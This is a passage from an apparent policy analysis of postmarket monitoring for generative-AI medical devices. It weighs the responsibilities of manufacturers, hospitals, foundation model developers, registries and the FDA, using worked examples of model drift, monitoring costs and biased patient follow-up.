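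The manufacturer should keep each conversation, along with the version of the model and prompt that produced it, at least until the FDA has reviewed the results. Otherwise nobody could check the manufacturer's count of unsafe conversations. Patients should know that the manufacturer keeps these records and that the device went on sale with less evidence than usual. The 2015 guidance already recommends that the labelling of an approved device describe the remaining uncertainty.

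Monitoring should be running before the first sale, since companies that start early tend to finish sooner. The FDA could set the first milestone at three months and limit the device to 2,000 conversations a month until the company delivers its data, so that delay costs the company revenue. For breakthrough devices, the agency already plans to schedule a public advisory committee meeting for soon after the data are due, and to cancel it if the results raise no questions. Doing the same here would require a company with missing or worrying data to explain itself in public on a date known from the start.

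## Who should do the monitoring, and who should answer for failures?

The manufacturer already answers to the FDA for the finished device, and the discussion paper starts from the same position. But a manufacturer can be answerable for a failure it could neither detect nor fix. Whether an injured patient can sue is a separate question, mostly for state law.

### What each party can see and change

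| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model developer | Requests to its model, if its contracts let it look, but not what happened to patients | The model |
| Manufacturer | The device's logs, complaints and test results | Prompts, retrieval sources, guardrails and the choice of model |
| Hospital | Diagnoses, admissions and its staff's corrections | Whether and how its staff use the device |
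| Clinician | The patient and the device's output | Whether to accept that output |
| Patient | Their own symptoms and what happened next | Whether to follow the advice |
| FDA | Reports and applications from every manufacturer, but little routine data from clinics | Whether the device stays on sale |

Suppose 100 small hospitals use software that drafts reports from chest X-rays, and an update to its foundation model raises the share of collapsed lungs the drafts miss from 5% to 15%. If each hospital sees two collapsed lungs a month, its radiologists go from correcting a missed one about every ten months to correcting one every three or four, a change nobody would notice. Across all 100 hospitals, the corrections rise from about 10 a month to about 30, which would almost never happen by chance. But they are recorded in 100 separate systems. The manufacturer learns of them only if the software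 sends the edited reports back, and the foundation model's developer, whose update caused the problem, doesn't learn of them at all.

The hospitals have no duty to report any of this, because the radiologists caught the errors and nobody was hurt.

The FDA could in principle spot a problem in a model that several companies use, which no manufacturer can do because each sees only its own device. If five companies build devices on the same model and all five report more errors in the same month, the model is the likely cause. But the FDA would need to know which model each device uses, and so far it has only announced that it will look for ways to tag devices that contain language models.

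Members of the FDA's advisory committee disagreed in 2024 about whether accountability lay with the agency, the manufacturers or the health systems, according to RAPS. Some asked whether the FDA should be involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo thought local governance probably mattered more than national governance, "because value sets are often local". That is a good argument for letting a hospital decide how cautious a tool should be, but local governance does not help with the X-ray example, where no single hospital has enough cases to see the fault.

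### Hospitals and doctors want the makers to do it

The FDA's 2025 request for comment on monitoring AI devices drew more than 100 comments, and the 2026 docket drew about five times as many. Hospitals and doctors took much the same position both times. In 2025, MedTech Dive reported that medical groups saw a need for monitoring but thought manufacturers should do it. Three days after the 2026 docket closed, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that provider groups were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for these devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

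"Developer" can mean the device manufacturer or the company that built the foundation model. The FDA has authority only over the manufacturer. A rule that made "developers" responsible would therefore leave the manufacturer to recover what it could from the model company by contract.

The American Hospital Association (AHA), which has nearly 5,000 member organisations, filed its recommendations on 19 October 2026, the last day for comments, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). In a December 2025 letter that explains the hospitals' reasoning at length, the AHA asked for monitoring standards that apply to vendors. These would include performance measures, thresholds that trigger a closer evaluation, and a duty to tell users how the device is performing. Depending on a device's classification, its manufacturer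 might revalidate it periodically or monitor it continuously.

The association's main reason is that many AI systems are a "black box", which makes it hard for a hospital to find flaws in them. This is a good reason not to ask hospitals to diagnose a faulty model, but a weaker one for leaving them out of monitoring. A hospital can record that a radiologist corrected a model's draft, or that a patient came back two days later, without seeing inside the model. The manufacturer often has no other way to get that information.

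The AHA also wants the FDA to confirm that monitoring standards would not cover the clinical decision support tools that Congress excluded from the definition of a device. It points out that some of these tools are meant to last only about six months. But if a hospital built one itself, the argument that makers are best placed to monitor would apply to the hospital.

The American College of Surgeons made a similar case in 2025, supporting monitoring but assigning it to vendors, not to surgeons or other clinicians. The American College of Radiology (ACR) made different requests when it wrote to the FDA after the agency's 2024 committee meeting. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that the ACR called for stronger oversight after sale. It wanted validation requirements specific to each site, which would set how often the site checked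 a device, as well as comparisons between sites and links to hospitals' existing quality assurance programmes. It also asked for draft guidance on monitoring foundation models, with tiers based on risk, and accepted that the FDA might need new powers from Congress.

The ACR's plan would give hospitals some of the monitoring work. The X-ray example shows why local checks alone would miss a moderate decline, and the ACR's proposal to compare sites would fix that. The ACR has relevant experience because it runs the ASSESS-AI registry, but it also has an interest in the outcome because the registry would probably gain members under such a rule.

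The American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Nearly everyone in this debate says they want a risk-based approach, but they mean different things by it. The AHA wants new duties for manufacturers that grow with the risk, while the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA) wants no special monitoring requirements except in special circumstances.

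### Device makers want to keep the existing rules

In its 2025 comments, the manufacturers' group AdvaMed warned that "duplicative or prescriptive" monitoring requirements could harm both patient safety and innovation. It preferred to rely on the quality management rules and international consensus standards. Olympus also wanted to use existing quality management structures, and Masimo supported a risk-based approach.

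AdvaMed's imaging division had made a related argument to the FDA about generative AI specifically. Al-Faruque reports that the division saw no need for new powers until someone had established whether the current framework had gaps. It noted that manufacturers must already show, before sale, how they control variation in a device's output.

The quality management rules have at least one gap, which Lenz identified. They do not require new verification when a device drifts. AdvaMed could fairly answer that this calls for one amendment, not a new system of universal requirements.

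The MDMA distinguished locked models, which do not change on their own, from models that keep learning from new data. It thought locked models might be low-risk enough to need no postmarket monitoring. This would suit a simple device running on the manufacturer's own computers, but not a chatbot that relies on another company's locked model, because that company could replace the model and even an unchanged model's advice goes out of date.

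In its comment, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) tries to accommodate more of the parties, perhaps because its members include device manufacturers, foundation model providers and health systems. It accepts that the FDA's two-axis risk framework could inform postmarket monitoring, as long as it does not become, in effect, a new classification system. The Chamber also asks the FDA to consider what is feasible for healthcare providers.

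The Chamber wants the risk assessment to reflect "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer" between a device's output and a clinical decision. That seems reasonable, since a radiologist who reads every draft will stop many errors, but it conflicts with what doctors' groups have asked for. If a manufacturer may monitor less because a clinician checks the output, the clinician becomes part of the safety system, whether or not anyone calls that monitoring. Somebody also has to confirm that the checking still happens, since clinicians sometimes follow bad advice. A manufacturer that wanted credit for human review could be asked to measure it, for example by giving radiologists archived cases with known errors in the drafts and counting how many errors they catch.

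There is little sign that positions changed between the two consultations. Provider groups still want the makers to be responsible. In its letter, the Chamber calls the FDA's framework "a meaningful conceptual advance", which is warmer than AdvaMed's language in 2025. But the Chamber is a different organisation, so its letter does not show that AdvaMed or the MDMA has changed its mind.

### Patients want to know more

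Patients who wrote to the FDA in 2025 were more concerned with what the monitoring would count than with which company did it. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a non-profit group for patients' rights in health technology, wrote that patients experience an AI error as extra visits, extra tests, confusion about a changed care plan, or distress when an automated output contradicts what they know about their own bodies. Traditional reporting measures rarely include these effects. Downing wanted evaluations to cover them, along with delays in care.

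Some of this would be hard to measure. An extra visit might be a mistake or sensible caution, and a patient may not know which. But the FDA's discussion paper already treats sending too many people to the emergency department as a safety problem, so a manufacturer would have to count unnecessary visits anyway. Measuring confusion and distress would require a survey, which is cheap to run inside an app.

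Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist who has a chronic illness, asked for disclosure when AI plays a part in a patient's care and when a model changes. Patients may ignore frequent notices, as most people ignore software update messages. A short public log of changes might work better, with direct notices only for updates that alter advice a patient has already received. A manufacturer could provide the log and notices only if its supplier told it about updates.

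### What monitoring costs, and who can afford it

Reviewing 800 conversations a month to catch a doubling of unsafe answers takes about 67 hours. If clinicians cost $150 an hour (an assumed figure), that is about $10,000 a month. The sample size depends on how rare the errors are, not on how many customers the company has, so the review would cost 20 cents per conversation for a manufacturer with 50,000 conversations a month and $5 for one with 2,000.

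The small company could review 800 conversations a quarter instead, at about $1.67 each. A fault would take longer to find but would reach fewer people. If the unsafe rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the small company's device would produce about 60 extra unsafe conversations in three months, while the large company's would produce 500 in one month. This is an argument for letting small manufacturers check less often, except where a single error could kill someone.

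Innolitics favors monitoring partly because companies pay for it as a running cost. This helps a company whose product is selling, but one with poor sales would still owe the $10,000 a month and might cut the reviewing first.

If each of the 100 hospitals in the X-ray example had to review 800 of its own drafts every month, together they would need about 6,700 hours of clinicians' time a month, compared with 67 hours for one shared sample. Some hospitals would not produce 800 drafts in a month.

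The AHA told the FDA that many rural and safety-net hospitals have not deployed AI tools, because they may lack the staff or money to govern and measure them. Requiring every hospital to monitor its AI devices could therefore keep the devices out of the places with the fewest specialists. The association suggested training, technical help and possibly grants, with several federal agencies taking part.

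If manufacturers had to do the monitoring, hospitals would probably still pay for it through higher prices. In the same letter, the AHA complains that companies have often passed their FDA fees on to hospitals this way. The advantage is that the manufacturer would do the work once and spread the cost over all its customers.

### Could another body share the work?

The FDA is considering a role for qualified independent third parties. Arnold & Porter report that these third parties could support benchmarking, carry out parts of a device's assessment, or supply expert clinicians to grade its answers. The FDA raises these roles for testing before sale, but the same third parties could rerun the tests afterwards.

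Al-Faruque reports that AdvaMed opposed third-party quality assurance laboratories for generative AI in its earlier letter, fearing that they would duplicate the FDA's work and might not understand a product's context well enough to judge it. Duplication is less of a concern after sale because the FDA does not routinely retest devices itself. The objection about context is more serious. A laboratory could tell a manufacturer that a chatbot now fails 10 cases it used to pass, but not that nurses at one hospital have started pasting in notes that cause errors.

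Small manufacturers would spend less using a shared benchmark than building their own, and Innolitics likes the idea partly because FDA reviewers could compare scores between products. But if every company used the same test, they would all miss the same faults. The body running the benchmark would have to keep the test cases secret, and it would need an income that did not depend on pleasing the companies it tested. If manufacturers could choose between competing assessors, they might choose the most lenient.

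Registries fill a different gap because they contain results from real patients. In the X-ray example, a registry that collected the drafts and final reports from all 100 hospitals could have detected the fault within about a month. It would have to receive the data automatically, since the hospitals with the fewest staff would be the first to stop filling in forms. A professional society is a natural host for a registry in its specialty, and could also write the criteria for an unsafe answer and train the clinicians who apply them. However, there is no obvious society to take on these roles for a chatbot that answers questions about anything.

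### Dividing the work

These positions would allow a fairly simple arrangement in which each party does the tasks it already has the information to do, and the manufacturer is responsible for all of them.

| Task | Who could do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the benchmark, review samples, track drift | Manufacturer | It holds the logs and can change or suspend the device |
| Return corrections and patient outcomes | Hospital | Nobody else has them in one place |
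| Announce model changes in advance | Foundation model developer | Only the developer knows before they happen |
| Pool results from many sites | Registry or professional society | A single hospital has too few cases |
| Compare devices built on the same model | FDA | It receives reports from every manufacturer |

The FDA cannot order hospitals to take part in monitoring, but it might be able to get their data through manufacturers. For a new type of device authorized through the De Novo route, the agency could require a monitoring plan that includes outcome data. The manufacturer would then have to write data-sharing into its contracts with hospitals. A manufacturer acting alone might drop that condition to win a customer, but if the requirement applied to every device of that type, its competitors would have to ask for the same thing.

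There is a case for holding manufacturers responsible even for failures that begin with a foundation model supplier, because they choose the supplier and patients have no say. Manufacturers could object that this is unfair because they do not control the model, and FDA slides on generative AI devices list this lack of control among the scientific challenges for regulators. But being held responsible gives manufacturers a reason to question suppliers, to pay more for one that promises notice of updates, or to run their own copy of a model.

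### When the patient is alone with the device

All of this works less well for a device that people use at home. UpDoc's patients at least have a clinician who set their treatment plan, but someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at night may have no clinician involved.

The patient is then the first person who could notice a failure, but is badly placed to do so. Elkin told the 2024 committee that generative AI presents information in a way that "seems more humanistic", which gives users the impression that it is intelligent, whether or not it is. A relative may be more sceptical but may never see the conversation.

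The manufacturer is the only other party with a record of what the chatbot advised, and it could message users two days later to ask what happened. Suppose the chatbot tells 1,000 people with chest pain to stay at home, and 10 of them have heart attacks. Of the 990 who are well, 297 (30%) reply. Only one of the 10 replies, because the others are in hospital or have died. The manufacturer would calculate a heart attack rate of 1 in 298, or 0.3%, when the true rate is 1%.

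The manufacturer therefore most needs to reach the people who do not reply, though in the worst cases only a relative could answer. Phoning the remaining 702 would take about 58 hours at five minutes each, less than the monthly review of conversations takes. The manufacturer would need phone numbers and consent, so it could not do this for an anonymous chatbot.

Emergency departments could help by asking patients with chest pain whether they had consulted an app before coming in. The question takes a few seconds, but a "yes" could oblige the hospital to file a report, which gives it a reason not to ask. A manufacturer could make reporting easier by letting patients share a conversation with the hospital from inside the app, with the model version attached, and by offering to prepare the report.
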